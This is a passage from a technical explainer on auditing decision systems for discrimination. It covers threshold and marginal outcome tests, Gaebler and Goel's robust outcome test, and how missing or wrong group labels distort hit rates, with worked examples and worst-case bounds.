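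A faster version of the test provides some evidence on whether the choice of curve matters. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) replaced the beta distribution with one based on a simple model, in which each pedestrian either has a weapon or doesn't, and the officer sees a noisy signal that tends to be higher for those who do. On 2.7 million police stops in New York City, this cut the time needed to analyse decisions to frisk from nearly two hours to under a minute. The two versions' thresholds had a correlation of 0.95, and both indicated discrimination against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. The exact curve therefore seems to matter little here. But both versions assume that the effects of race and place add together, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

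The threshold test would be hard to use for many classifiers because an audit often compares only two groups, such as UK and non-UK nationals. If the auditor divided the country into D regions, there would be 4D observed rates but 4D + 2 unknowns. Adding regions would not close this gap, so the priors would have to supply the missing information. With three groups, the observed rates outnumber the unknowns once there are at least five regions.

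### Finding the marginal cases

A more direct approach is to measure outcomes for people at the threshold. Some courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used these differences to study marginal defendants, those whom judges only just release. If judges are biased against Black defendants, marginal white defendants should commit more pre-trial misconduct than marginal Black defendants.

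For example, suppose out of every 100 white defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 65, of whom 14 do. The five additional releases led to two additional cases of misconduct, a marginal rate of 40%. If the same calculation for Black defendants gave 20%, the judges would appear to hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus five more. This is false if one judge is better at recognising who is dangerous.

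Judges who pass this test may still discriminate, because accurate statistical discrimination leaves marginal outcomes equal. This seems to matter in practice. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination, and finds evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

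The problem that Canay and colleagues identify, that a judge may also give weight to things like a defendant's job, remains even if a researcher knows the marginal outcomes perfectly. In their model, judge z releases a defendant of race r with other characteristics v when

E[Δ | r, v] ≤ τ(z, r, v).

The left side is the misconduct that release is expected to cause, and the right side is the amount the judge will tolerate, which combines the cost of detention, any errors of prediction or measurement, and any racial preference. Canay and colleagues prove that if τ depends on v, the marginal gap can be positive, negative or zero whether the judge is unbiased or biased in either direction, even when both sides of the inequality change smoothly with v. If τ depends only on the judge and the defendant's race, the gap in marginal outcomes equals the gap in τ.

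Suppose a judge releases defendants who have jobs if their risk is below 40% and those without jobs if it is below 20%, because detained defendants would lose their jobs. The judge applies this rule to both races. White defendants with jobs have risks between 30% and 50%, and those without jobs are all above 60%. Black defendants with jobs are all below 10%, and those without jobs are between 10% and 30%. The marginal white defendant then has a job and a 40% risk, while the marginal Black defendant has no job and a 20% risk. The test indicates bias against Black defendants, even if the same share of each race has jobs. Unless the researcher knows who has a job, they cannot distinguish this judge from one who applies a limit of 40% to white defendants and 20% to Black defendants.

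Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test is still informative if bias is defined slightly differently. Hull calls a judge unbiased if the decisions could have come from applying a single threshold to accurate predictions of misconduct, based on some set of information that includes race. Under such a rule, everyone at the margin has the same predicted risk, and because the predictions are accurate, marginal misconduct must be equal across races. Unequal marginal outcomes therefore prove that the judge is not following such a rule. The reason could be racial preference, a mistaken stereotype or the pursuit of another aim, which Hull calls "omitted payoff bias".

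How risk changes further from the margin can narrow this down. If a judge releases people in order of accurately predicted risk, each additional release should be riskier than the last. If risk doesn't rise this way within one of the races, racial preference combined with accurate prediction can't explain the decisions, and the judge must be making mistakes or pursuing another aim. Rising risk in both groups is weaker evidence that preference does explain them. Risk rises this way in the example above, so Hull's method would describe the judge as behaving as if biased against Black defendants. Hull accepts that this describes the decisions and not the judge's real motives.

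Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues' definition requires the researcher to say what information the judge had, which is difficult when judges form impressions in person. A judge might overlook half the file, predict accurately from the rest and apply one threshold to everybody. Such a judge passes under Hull's approach, which seems right, whereas under Canay and colleagues' approach the test is uninformative. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the data show but disagree about what should count as bias.

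### A classifier with more than one aim

This dispute is less troubling for a classifier whose score alone decides who is flagged. Hull shows that the marginal test then measures the difference in calibration at the cut-off, which equals the difference in effective thresholds. An agency could also create marginal cases by lowering the cut-off slightly for a random sample of people, then compare how often the additional flags proved right in each group. Hull describes this kind of experiment as the ideal for judges, but it would be much easier to run on software.

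The problem returns if an agency trains a classifier to predict one outcome and then uses it for several purposes. A benefits agency, for example, might train a model to predict fraud but want to protect money as well as catch offenders. Suppose it multiplies the chance of fraud by the amount requested and flags any request with an expected loss of at least £300. It will flag a £400 request when the chance of fraud reaches 75%, and a £1,000 request when it reaches 30%. If one group tends to make larger requests, a much smaller share of its marginal requests will be fraudulent. An outcome test that counts cases of fraud would indicate a double standard, but one that measures the money lost to fraud would not, since the marginal request in each group has an expected loss of £300.

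An auditor could deal with this by measuring the outcome in pounds or by comparing requests of similar size. Canay and colleagues' result allows the threshold to vary with anything the researcher can also see. But this treats the size of the request as a legitimate reason for the difference, which is a legal and ethical judgement. Adjusting for it could conceal discrimination, just as adjusting for neighbourhood could conceal redlining. If the agency had told the public that it selected people only by their chance of fraud, Hull's argument would apply, and the unequal marginal hit rates would show the claim was false.

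Sometimes the new purpose involves a different outcome. A court might decide who is too dangerous to release using a score designed to predict missed hearings. Suppose defendants at the cut-off miss hearings equally often in both groups, but those in one group commit twice as many violent offences. The tool's effective thresholds are then equal for missed hearings but unequal for violent offences. The auditor needs to test the outcome that justifies the decision, and if there are several, passing on one doesn't show that the tool would pass on the others.

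### When decision rates and hit rates agree

The robust outcome test needs neither random assignment nor a full model of risk. If a group's members receive the decision more often than another group's and the decision proves right less often, the test indicates that the group faces a lower threshold. If both rates are higher or both are lower, the test is inconclusive. A lower threshold is a disadvantage for searches and fraud flags but an advantage for loans.

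If a fraud classifier flags older claimants more often than others but has a lower hit rate for them, a lower threshold for older claimants can explain both facts. A difference in risk alone can't, because if fewer older claimants were high-risk, a classifier with equal thresholds should flag them less often.

This works only if "fewer of them are high-risk" means the same thing throughout the range of risk. The monotone likelihood ratio property ensures this. The property holds if the ratio f_1(r)/f_0(r) only rises or only falls as risk r increases, where f_0 and f_1 are the densities of the two groups' risk distributions. Equivalently, the proportion of people at risk r who belong to group 1 moves in only one direction as r increases.

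Gaebler and Goel's theorem assumes this property, and that each group has some people at every level of risk between 0 and 1. Suppose that

0 < P(D=1 | G=1) < P(D=1 | G=0)

and

P(Y=1 | D=1, G=1) > P(Y=1 | D=1, G=0).

Then t_0 < t_1. Group 0 receives the decision more often and with less success, so it faces the lower threshold.

The proof uses two consequences of the property, both about the higher-risk group, meaning the group in which the outcome is more common overall. First, at any level of risk, the share of people above that level is at least as large in the higher-risk group as in the other. Second, the average risk among the people above that level is at least as high in the higher-risk group.

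Now suppose the theorem is wrong, so that both conditions hold but t_1 ≤ t_0. If group 1 is the higher-risk group, then

P(R ≥ t_1 | G=1) ≥ P(R ≥ t_0 | G=1) ≥ P(R ≥ t_0 | G=0).

The first step holds because lowering a threshold can only bring in more people, and the second holds because group 1 has more people above any given level. So group 1 receives the decision at least as often as group 0, which contradicts the condition on decision rates.

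If group 0 is the higher-risk group instead, then

E[R | R ≥ t_0, G=0] ≥ E[R | R ≥ t_0, G=1] ≥ E[R | R ≥ t_1, G=1].

The first step holds because group 0 has the higher average risk above any given level, and the second holds because lowering a threshold adds lower-risk cases. These averages are the hit rates, so group 0's hit rate is at least as high as group 1's, which contradicts the condition on hit rates. There is a contradiction either way, so t_0 must be lower than t_1.

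The auditor doesn't have to know which group has the higher risk. Under the property, at least one of the two tests, the benchmark test or the outcome test, always points in the right direction. The auditor can't tell which one, but when the tests agree, both are right. Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version, which covers decision makers who follow their thresholds only loosely and outcomes measured in amounts, such as the return on a loan.

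### When risk is easier to judge in one group

The property tends to fail when the available information separates high-risk from low-risk people much better in one group than in the other. Many people in the first group then have risks near 0 or 1, while more people in the second have risks in the middle. As risk increases, the ratio of the first group's density to the second's falls and then rises, so it doesn't move in one direction.

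This could easily happen with a classifier that has detailed records for one group and thin records for another. Suppose 20% of requests in each group are fraudulent and the classifier flags everyone with a risk of at least 25%. With thin records, it can only divide group A into two halves, with risks of 10% and 30%. With better records, it can separate group B into three-quarters with a 2% risk and one-quarter with a 74% risk. It flags 50% of group A with a hit rate of 30%, and 25% of group B with a hit rate of 74%. The robust test wrongly indicates that group A faces a lower threshold, although the threshold is 25% for both groups.

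Gaebler and Goel give a similar example with smooth curves. A lender applies a 50% threshold to everyone, approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and sees repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The robust test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group, whose risks are more spread out. The test can also get the direction backwards. In Simoiu and colleagues' second situation with red and blue drivers, it would indicate discrimination against red drivers when the discrimination is actually against blue drivers.

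Gaebler and Goel suggest that a failure of this kind may be a reason for suspicion, since a decision maker might have ignored useful information about one group on purpose, as in redlining. An inside auditor can look for such a failure by correcting any miscalibration and then plotting the distribution of risk in each group, but an outside auditor usually can't.

In DWP's results, the classifier flagged the oldest claimants more often and was right about them less often, so the robust test would indicate a lower effective threshold for them. The two rates together are better evidence of this than the low hit rate alone because they rule out the explanation that older claimants are simply a lower-risk group, though the classifier may still have less useful information about them.

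### Four simulations and 56 police agencies

To see how often the property holds, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions in four settings: loan default among 130,000 applicants to an online lending platform; rearrest among about 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida; weapon possession among pedestrians stopped in New York; and bar exam passage among law students. In each, they compared Black and Hispanic people with white people. The proportion belonging to one group generally rose or fell steadily with risk, though not perfectly.

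This is encouraging, but Gaebler and Goel knew the outcomes only for people who had received loans or whom officers had frisked, and they lacked some of the information that the decision makers had. If an officer can see something that predicts risk better for one group, the true risk distributions may differ more in shape than the estimated ones. The lending data didn't include race, so Gaebler and Goel assigned each applicant the most likely race given their name and location.

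They then treated the estimated distributions as the truth and simulated decisions with every combination of thresholds for the two groups. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did report discrimination, it was nearly always right about the direction. The standard outcome test often reported discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the decision maker had favoured. Results were similar when the simulated decision makers followed their thresholds only roughly. The simulations show that the robust test works despite violations of the size found in these four cases, but not how common larger violations are.

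Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. They included the 56 agencies that had each stopped at least 1,000 Black, 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white people. They excluded some kinds of stops, such as those involving outstanding warrants, parole or probation. The robust test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people when deciding whom to search, and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

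The standard outcome test suggests that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible because it conflicts with many earlier studies of police discrimination. That is a good reason to distrust the standard test, but the robust test doesn't refute its results. In those agencies, police generally searched Black people more often and found contraband in a larger share of those searches, so the robust test is inconclusive.

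The California findings also depend on the likelihood ratio property, which Gaebler and Goel couldn't check there because officers record many details only when they search someone. They relied instead on the pattern in the New York data, which cover pedestrians, whereas most of the California stops were of drivers. They also think the group more likely to have contraband was probably different in the two places. Still, for the test to have gone wrong in most of the 33 agencies, Black people's risk would have to be consistently harder to judge than white people's. Simoiu and colleagues' suggestion about nervous behaviour offers one explanation of how this could happen.

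### An inconclusive result clears no one

The robust test avoids many false alarms by returning inconclusive results, so an inconclusive result is only weak evidence of equal treatment. If one group is much higher-risk than the other, it will tend to have both a higher decision rate and a higher hit rate, even if the decision maker applies a somewhat lower threshold to it. The test can then detect only severe discrimination. In Gaebler and Goel's simulations, this was a particular problem for law school admissions, where bar passage rates differed greatly between groups.

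Raleigh may be a real example. The robust test is inconclusive there because Black drivers had both a higher search rate and a higher hit rate, but the threshold test indicated discrimination against them. Across North Carolina, the robust test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and against white drivers in one. In the other 42, the search and hit rates conflicted, so an auditor could either accept the threshold test's stronger assumptions or go without an answer.

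Under its rule for reading its own figures, DWP counts its result for couples as good because the flag rate and the hit rate were both low, but the robust test is inconclusive about couples. DWP's rule and the robust test identify the same cases for concern, but Gaebler and Goel's theorem does not justify treating the remaining cases as fair.

The test also doesn't estimate how large a double standard is, and, like every outcome test, it needs an unbiased record of outcomes. In most respects it requires less data than the alternatives. But because it uses decision rates, it requires the group membership of people who weren't flagged as well as those who were, so missing labels can affect both the decision rates and the outcome rates.

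### Peer review at the borderline

In *Bias at the Borderline* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki combine the robust test with a focus on marginal cases in academic peer review. They examined submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior reviewer called an area chair makes the final decision. The researchers selected 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose average scores were close to the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. The chance within this band still ranged from about 12% to 86%, so many of the papers weren't truly marginal.

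Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether area chairs set a higher bar for papers with no author from a top-25 institution, papers from outside rich Western countries, and papers with at least one author whose name suggested she was a woman. Among papers with the same scores, those with no author from a top institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the others. If this gap reflected a higher bar, the accepted papers from that group should have turned out better than other accepted papers. The researchers measured this with citations, two measures of novelty and a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work. For rejected papers, they used the same measures plus the standing of the venue that eventually published them. This gave 27 tests across the three comparisons.

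After correction for the number of tests, none showed a difference in outcomes that matched a difference in acceptance rates. Accepted papers from outside the top institutions received fewer citations. Accepted papers from outside rich Western countries received more, which would count as discrimination under a standard outcome test, but these papers were slightly more likely to be accepted than others with the same score. The robust test therefore did not indicate discrimination against any group.

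This result doesn't rule out discrimination, for several reasons. Citations are a much less neutral outcome than contraband. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere, which would hide a higher bar for papers from elsewhere. Ten of the 27 tests, including both citation tests for gender, produced no usable measure of uncertainty. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their design as inspired by the robust test, and it departs from the theorem in two ways. It compares acceptance rates at equal scores, whereas Gaebler and Goel use overall rates, and it also tests rejected papers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

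The acceptance gap may point to a different kind of discrimination. It was 3.4 points for papers that the authors had posted online under their names, and only 0.2 points for the rest. This difference would make sense if area chairs sometimes recognised the authors and took a famous institution as a sign of quality. ICLR's anonymous review is meant to prevent that, but an outcome test would not detect this discrimination if the area chairs' inference were accurate. The evidence for the gap was somewhat weak in the original data, because randomly shuffling the institution labels often produced a gap as large. It was stronger in 5,486 borderline papers from 2026, where the gap was 2.8 points and shuffling produced one that large only about 3% of the time.

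Some group labels were also missing. The records for 2019 and 2020 identify authors by email address instead of by a profile that lists their institution, so the results on institutional prestige cover only 2021 onwards. The loss is probably small, because the conference had only 395 borderline papers in 2019, compared with 3,613 in 2025. It also affected every paper in those two years, whatever institution its authors came from.

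## How missing group labels distort a hit rate

In most audits, group labels are missing for some people, rather than for whole years as in the ICLR study, and those people may differ from the rest. Auditors usually drop the cases without labels, which statisticians call a complete-case analysis. How far this distorts a hit rate depends less on how many labels are missing than on whether correct flags are more likely to have a group label than incorrect ones.

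### Why labels are missing

Group labels are sometimes missing because the law forbids lenders to ask for them. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A lender may ask to test its own compliance, but must tell applicants that they need not answer. The main exception is mortgages. CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask people applying for a loan to buy or refinance a main home. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender must note their race and sex from appearance or surname where possible. Small-business lenders will have to start collecting such data about owners in January 2028, under a rule that the bureau revised in May 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version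 of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* notes that regulators will no longer automatically treat a low response rate as evidence that the lender discouraged answers.

The bureau rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026 to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). On that reading, a lender whose score was accidentally miscalibrated for one group would not break the Act. Two organisations sued over the rewrite in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

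New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must leave out people whose sex or race is unknown, and *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York requires only a count of them. The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also forbids auditors to infer the missing data, so they must use a complete-case analysis.

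The European Union's AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

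Article 4a allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data are inadequate for the task. It also bars anyone from passing the sensitive data to another party, which could keep the labels from an outside auditor. The article creates no duty to test for the newly covered users and systems, and permission to use a label doesn't help if nobody has collected it.

Even where the law allows asking about group membership, people can refuse to answer, as many of DWP's claimants did. In other settings, an official supplies the label. Several US states require police to record the race they perceive, and California forbids them to ask the driver. Kher and Hardin (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data*, point out that officers sometimes choose not to guess. Officers may also have a motive to leave race unrecorded, since the record exists partly to hold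 them to account.

Labels can also arrive late. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues followed 5,310,700 adult patients of more than 1,000 American primary care practices. All had their race recorded by early 2024, but for over 73% this happened after the first opportunity to report it, and for over half, the delay was at least 60 days. Patients with delays were older, visited more often and were less healthy. An auditor using only the labels available at the time would therefore have studied a healthier set of patients than the practices served.

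### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Group labels are missing completely at random if every person is equally likely to lack one, whatever their group, outcome or other characteristics. A computer fault that erased a random tenth of the labels would have this effect.

Group labels are missing at random if the chance that a label is missing depends only on things the auditor can see for everybody. For example, one benefit office may ask about ethnicity less often than another, but each office is equally likely to ask any of its claimants. The name is misleading because the missing labels can follow a strong pattern, although the auditor has the information needed to adjust for it.

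Group labels are missing not at random if the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself, or on something else the auditor can't see. For example, members of one ethnic group might distrust the benefits agency and skip the ethnicity question more often than others in the same circumstances. Kher and Hardin call this "non-ignorable" and warn that it can badly bias estimates.

Knowing whether group labels are missing at random isn't enough to tell how an outcome test will be affected. The test compares hits with misses, so the effect depends on how often each is labeled. Every hit rate can be correct even if labels are missing not at random, while labels missing at random can create a false gap between groups.

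### The odds formula

Consider the people in group g whom a classifier flagged. Let h_g be their true hit rate, a_g the share of hits with a recorded group, and b_g the share of misses with a recorded group. If the classifier flagged N members of the group, the auditor will see

N × h_g × a_g hits and N × (1 − h_g) × b_g misses.

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a hit among recorded cases, meaning the number of hits for each miss. N cancels, and if h*_g is the recorded hit rate,

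h*_g / (1 − h*_g) = [h_g / (1 − h_g)] × (a_g / b_g).

A group's recorded odds of a hit are its true odds multiplied by its recording ratio, a_g / b_g, where a_g is the share of the group's hits that have a label and b_g is the share of its misses that do. The recorded hit rate is too high when this ratio is above 1, because hits are then more likely than misses to have a label, and too low when it is below 1.

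Suppose a fraud classifier flags 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 flags in each group are right. Both true hit rates are 20%, or odds of 0.25. In group A, 90% of hits and 60% of misses have a recorded group, so the recording ratio is 1.5. In group B, the figure is 90% for both, so the ratio is 1. The auditor sees:

| | Hits | Misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as group A | 180 | 480 | 27.3% |
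| Recorded as group B | 180 | 720 | 20.0% |
| No group recorded | 40 | 400 | 9.1% |

The two groups have identical true hit rates, but their measured rates differ by 7.3 percentage points. The outcome test would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier flags group B on weaker grounds. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in this error.

The recording ratio can differ from 1 even if nobody looks at the outcome before filling in the label. People planning fraud may skip optional questions, which would push the ratio below 1. If staff collect the label later, a confirmed fraud may lead to an interview and a full file, while an honest claimant is paid without further contact, which would push the ratio above 1. The ratio would differ between groups if, for example, staff writing up a fraud were more likely to record the person's ethnicity when that person belonged to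 a minority.

### When only the group matters

If recording depends only on group, a_g equals b_g within each group, the recording ratio is 1, and both observed hit rates are correct on average. Suppose each group has 1,000 flagged people and a true hit rate of 20%, and that 90% of those in group A have a label but only 30% in group B, with the same percentages for hits and misses. The auditor sees 180 hits and 720 misses in group A, and 60 hits and 240 misses in group B. Both observed rates are still 20%, but group B's is less precise because its labelled sample is smaller.

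These labels are missing not at random, because the chance that a label is recorded depends on the label itself. The outcome test still works because it uses each group's hit rate separately, and losing a random 70% of a group's flagged members doesn't change the proportion of hits among the rest.

The overall response rate is therefore a poor guide to bias. In this example, group B's hit rate is accurate even though only 30% of its flagged members have labels. In the earlier example, 66% of group A's flagged members had labels, but its hit rate was 7.3 points too high. DWP's 70% minimum limits how wrong the results can be, which is the idea behind worst-case bounds, but results with a lower response rate aren't necessarily wrong.

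Requiring that recording depend on group alone is demanding, because within the group, recording must be unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome, including the classifier's own score. Suppose half of a group's flagged members have a 60% risk of fraud and half have a 90% risk, so the true hit rate is 75%. If only half of the lower-risk people have a group label but all of the higher-risk people do, the hit rate among people with labels is 80%.

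An inside auditor with the scores can calculate the hit rate for people right at the cut-off. If recording depends on group and score but on nothing else related to fraud, then hits and misses in the same group with the same score are equally likely to have a label. The hit rate at the cut-off will then be correct (60% in this example), even though the average for everyone flagged is not. But if they aren't equally likely to have a label, the odds formula applies at the cut-off too, and having the scores doesn't remove the distortion.

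### When the outcome matters equally in both groups

If the recording ratio is the same in both groups but isn't 1, the recorded hit rates are wrong. But the missing labels multiply both groups' odds of a hit by the same number, so the group with the higher true hit rate still has the higher recorded one, and equal hit rates stay equal.

The size of the gap does change. If the true rates are 20% and 30% and the recording ratio is 2 in both groups, the recorded rates are 33.3% and 46.2%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12.8. With a ratio of one-half, the recorded rates are 11.1% and 17.6%, and the gap shrinks to 6.5 points. The odds ratio, one group's odds divided by the other's, is 1.71 in all three cases. An auditor who thinks recording depends on the outcome equally in both groups should therefore compare odds, because a ratio of hit rates, like the one DWP reports, would change with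 the recording ratio.

Something similar happened with some of the delayed medical records. Gosciak and colleagues calculated how common several conditions and procedures were in each racial group among 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018. They first used the labels available just after the quarter ended, when 59.06% of the patients had one, and then the labels that arrived later. The health data stayed fixed, so any change in the rates came from the labels. The same formula applies here, although these are rates among all patients rather than hit rates.

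The early estimates for a blood test used in diabetes care were too low in all five racial groups, by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points. Because every estimate was too low, the errors partly cancelled in the differences between groups, which were wrong by only 1.3 points on average. The errors cancelled less for electrocardiograms, where the early estimate was 1.1 points too low for Native American patients but 3.4 to 5.0 points too low for the other groups.

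### When the ratio differs between groups

A difference in recording ratios can do more than change the size of a gap. The recorded odds ratio between groups A and B equals the true odds ratio multiplied by A's recording ratio divided by B's. Keeping the ratios of 1.5 and 1 from the fraud example, and changing only group B's true hit rate, gives three results:

| Effect on the gap | True rate, A | True rate, B | Recorded rate, A | Recorded rate, B |
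|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 20% | 20% | 27.3% | 20% |
| Hidden | 20% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Reversed | 20% | 25% | 27.3% | 25% |

In the last row, the classifier is right less often about group A, but an auditor would conclude that it is right less often about group B. The auditor might then identify the wrong group as the victim of a double standard.

In the Arkansas medical records, the labels available just after the quarter suggested almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, with nearly complete labels, the difference for that same quarter was more than 5 points, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Errors were often larger in small samples. Among individual practices, 13.39% of the estimates for a racial group were wrong by more than 10 points.

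When labels are delayed, an auditor can return to an old set of cases after the labels arrive, measure each group's recording ratio, and consider whether it is likely to be similar for recent cases. This check doesn't cover people whose labels never arrive. Gosciak and colleagues excluded roughly 900,000 patients who never reported a race or whose entries software couldn't interpret, and those patients may differ from people who reported late.

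When labels are missing at random, an auditor can correct the hit rates by weighting. Suppose everyone in group A deals with a northern office, which records the group of 90% of hits and 60% of misses, and everyone in group B deals with a southern office, which records the group of 90% of both. A complete-case analysis shows a false gap, with hit rates of 27.3% for group A and 20% for group B. Because the auditor knows the office and outcome for every flagged person, they can calculate each office's labelling rates and use them as weights. In the northern office, weighting each labelled miss by 1/0.6 and each labelled hit by 1/0.9 turns 480 misses into 800 and 180 hits into 200, which brings group A's hit rate back to 20%.

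Weighting fails if the same office handles both groups but records group membership more often for one than for the other. The auditor would see only that 90% of all hits and 75% of all misses have a label. Weighting by those figures gives hit rates of 23.8% for group A and 17.2% for group B, so most of the false gap remains. The auditor could not detect the mistake from the data, because the table of recorded cases would be the same if the true hit rates were 23.8% and 17.2% and the office had labelled both groups equally often. Of the 400 unlabelled misses, 320 belong to group A in the first situation and 160 in the second.

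An auditor in this position can still calculate how different the recording ratios would have to be to explain the result. If the recorded hit rates are 30% and 20%, the odds ratio is 1.71, so the first group's recording ratio would have to be 1.71 times the second's for the true rates to be equal. This would happen if, for example, 90% of the first group's hits but only 53% of its misses had a label, while the second group's hits and misses were equally likely to have one. Such a difference seems less likely if claimants record their group on a form before any check than if investigators record it afterwards.

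### Why decision rates are more fragile

Unlike the outcome test, the benchmark test needs labels for people who weren't flagged, and often no single file covers both flagged and unflagged people. Auditors usually compare the people flagged with an outside estimate of the population, such as a census. This comparison is distorted even if the chance of having a recorded label depends only on group. Suppose the classifier flags 100 out of 1,000 people in each group, and 90% of flagged people in group A but 60% in group B have a label. The auditor will calculate flag rates of 9% and 6% instead of 10% for both, although the hit rates will be unaffected.

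Knowles and colleagues compared hit rates for Black and white drivers searched in Maryland. If officers had left out the race of half the Black drivers they searched, regardless of whether they found contraband, the recorded Black share of searches would have fallen from 63% to 46%, but the hit rate for Black drivers would still have been 34%.

If one file covers everyone and the chance that a label is recorded depends only on group, the flag rates are correct too, because flagged and unflagged people in each group are missing labels at the same rate. But flagged people often have more contact with staff, which gives staff more chances to record a label. The odds formula then applies, with flagged and unflagged people in place of hits and misses. If 90% of flagged people and 60% of unflagged people in one group have a label, a true flag rate of 20% appears to be 27.3%.

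In the worked example in New York City's rules, an imaginary hiring tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%). The audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 100 of them were Black and the tool had selected 80 of those 100, its selection rate for Black applicants would be 51%, and the gap would almost disappear. The rules don't require the auditor to publish how many of the 250 the tool selected, so a reader can't tell whether this is possible.

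Errors in the recorded flag rate and hit rate can together mislead the robust outcome test. Suppose a classifier applies the same threshold to two groups with the same risks, flagging 20% of each with a 20% hit rate. In group A, labels are missing at random, so both recorded rates stay at about 20%. In group B, people tend to supply their details when they complain about a mistaken flag, so 90% of the people wrongly flagged have a label, compared with 60% of everyone else. For every 1,000 members of group B, the auditor sees 24 hits, 144 misses and 480 unflagged people, which gives a recorded flag rate of 26% and a recorded hit rate of 14%. Group B appears to be flagged more often and less accurately than group A, so the robust test would wrongly indicate that group B faces a lower threshold.

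### Labels that are wrong

A label can also be wrong, for instance when a lender guesses an applicant's race from their surname. If mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, they mix the groups and usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose police search 1,000 white drivers and 1,000 Hispanic drivers and find contraband on 30% of the white drivers and 20% of the Hispanic drivers. If officers record 300 of the Hispanic drivers as white, without regard to what the search found, the hit rate for drivers recorded as white falls to 27.7%, while the rate for those recorded as Hispanic stays at 20%.

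Mistakes that depend on the outcome can distort hit rates much more. The economist Elizabeth Luh studied Texas state troopers who recorded some minority drivers as white, and found signs that they did so more often when a search had turned up nothing. If the searches of all 300 misrecorded drivers in the example had turned up nothing, the hit rate would be 28.6% for drivers recorded as Hispanic and 23.1% for those recorded as white. The outcome test would then suggest bias against white drivers. If the officers had left those 300 labels blank, the rates would have been 28.6% and 30%, which hides most of the gap but doesn't reverse it. The auditor could also have seen that labels were missing, whereas wrong labels leave the file looking complete.

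## Worst-case bounds on the hit-rate gap

An auditor can count missing group labels, unlike wrong ones. The file shows how many flagged people have no recorded group and how many of those flags were correct. The auditor can use these counts to calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest hit-rate gaps that any assignment of the unrecorded people to groups could produce. The recorded labels and outcomes must be correct for the bounds to hold, but the reason the other labels are missing does not matter.

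The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed the general theory in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (1995), which covers what can be known about an average when people skip survey questions. They treated separately the case where group membership is missing but the outcome is known, because the known outcomes make the bounds narrower than they would be if both were missing.

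### The formulas

Suppose a classifier has flagged n_A people recorded as group A, of whom h_A are hits, and n_B people recorded as group B, of whom h_B are hits. (Here h is a count of people, whereas in the odds formula it was a rate.) It has also flagged m₁ hits and m₀ misses whose group is unrecorded. If i of those hits and j of those misses belong to group A and the rest to group B, the gap between A's hit rate and B's is

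(h_A + i) / (n_A + i + j) − (h_B + m₁ − i) / (n_B + m₁ − i + m₀ − j).

Moving an unrecorded hit from B to A raises A's hit rate and lowers B's, so the gap goes up. Moving an unrecorded miss from B to A lowers A's hit rate and raises B's, so the gap goes down. The gap is therefore largest when all the unrecorded hits belong to A and all the unrecorded misses to B:

largest gap = (h_A + m₁) / (n_A + m₁) − h_B / (n_B + m₀).

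It is smallest when the hits all belong to B and the misses all belong to A:

smallest gap = h_A / (n_A + m₀) − (h_B + m₁) / (n_B + m₁).

Each of these bounds comes from an assignment that could be true, so no method could give narrower bounds without further information. Economists call such bounds sharp. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, contrasts them with outer bounds, which are easier to calculate and certain to contain the truth but may include values that the data rule out. Here the sharp bounds are easy to calculate because A's highest possible hit rate and B's lowest come from the same assignment.

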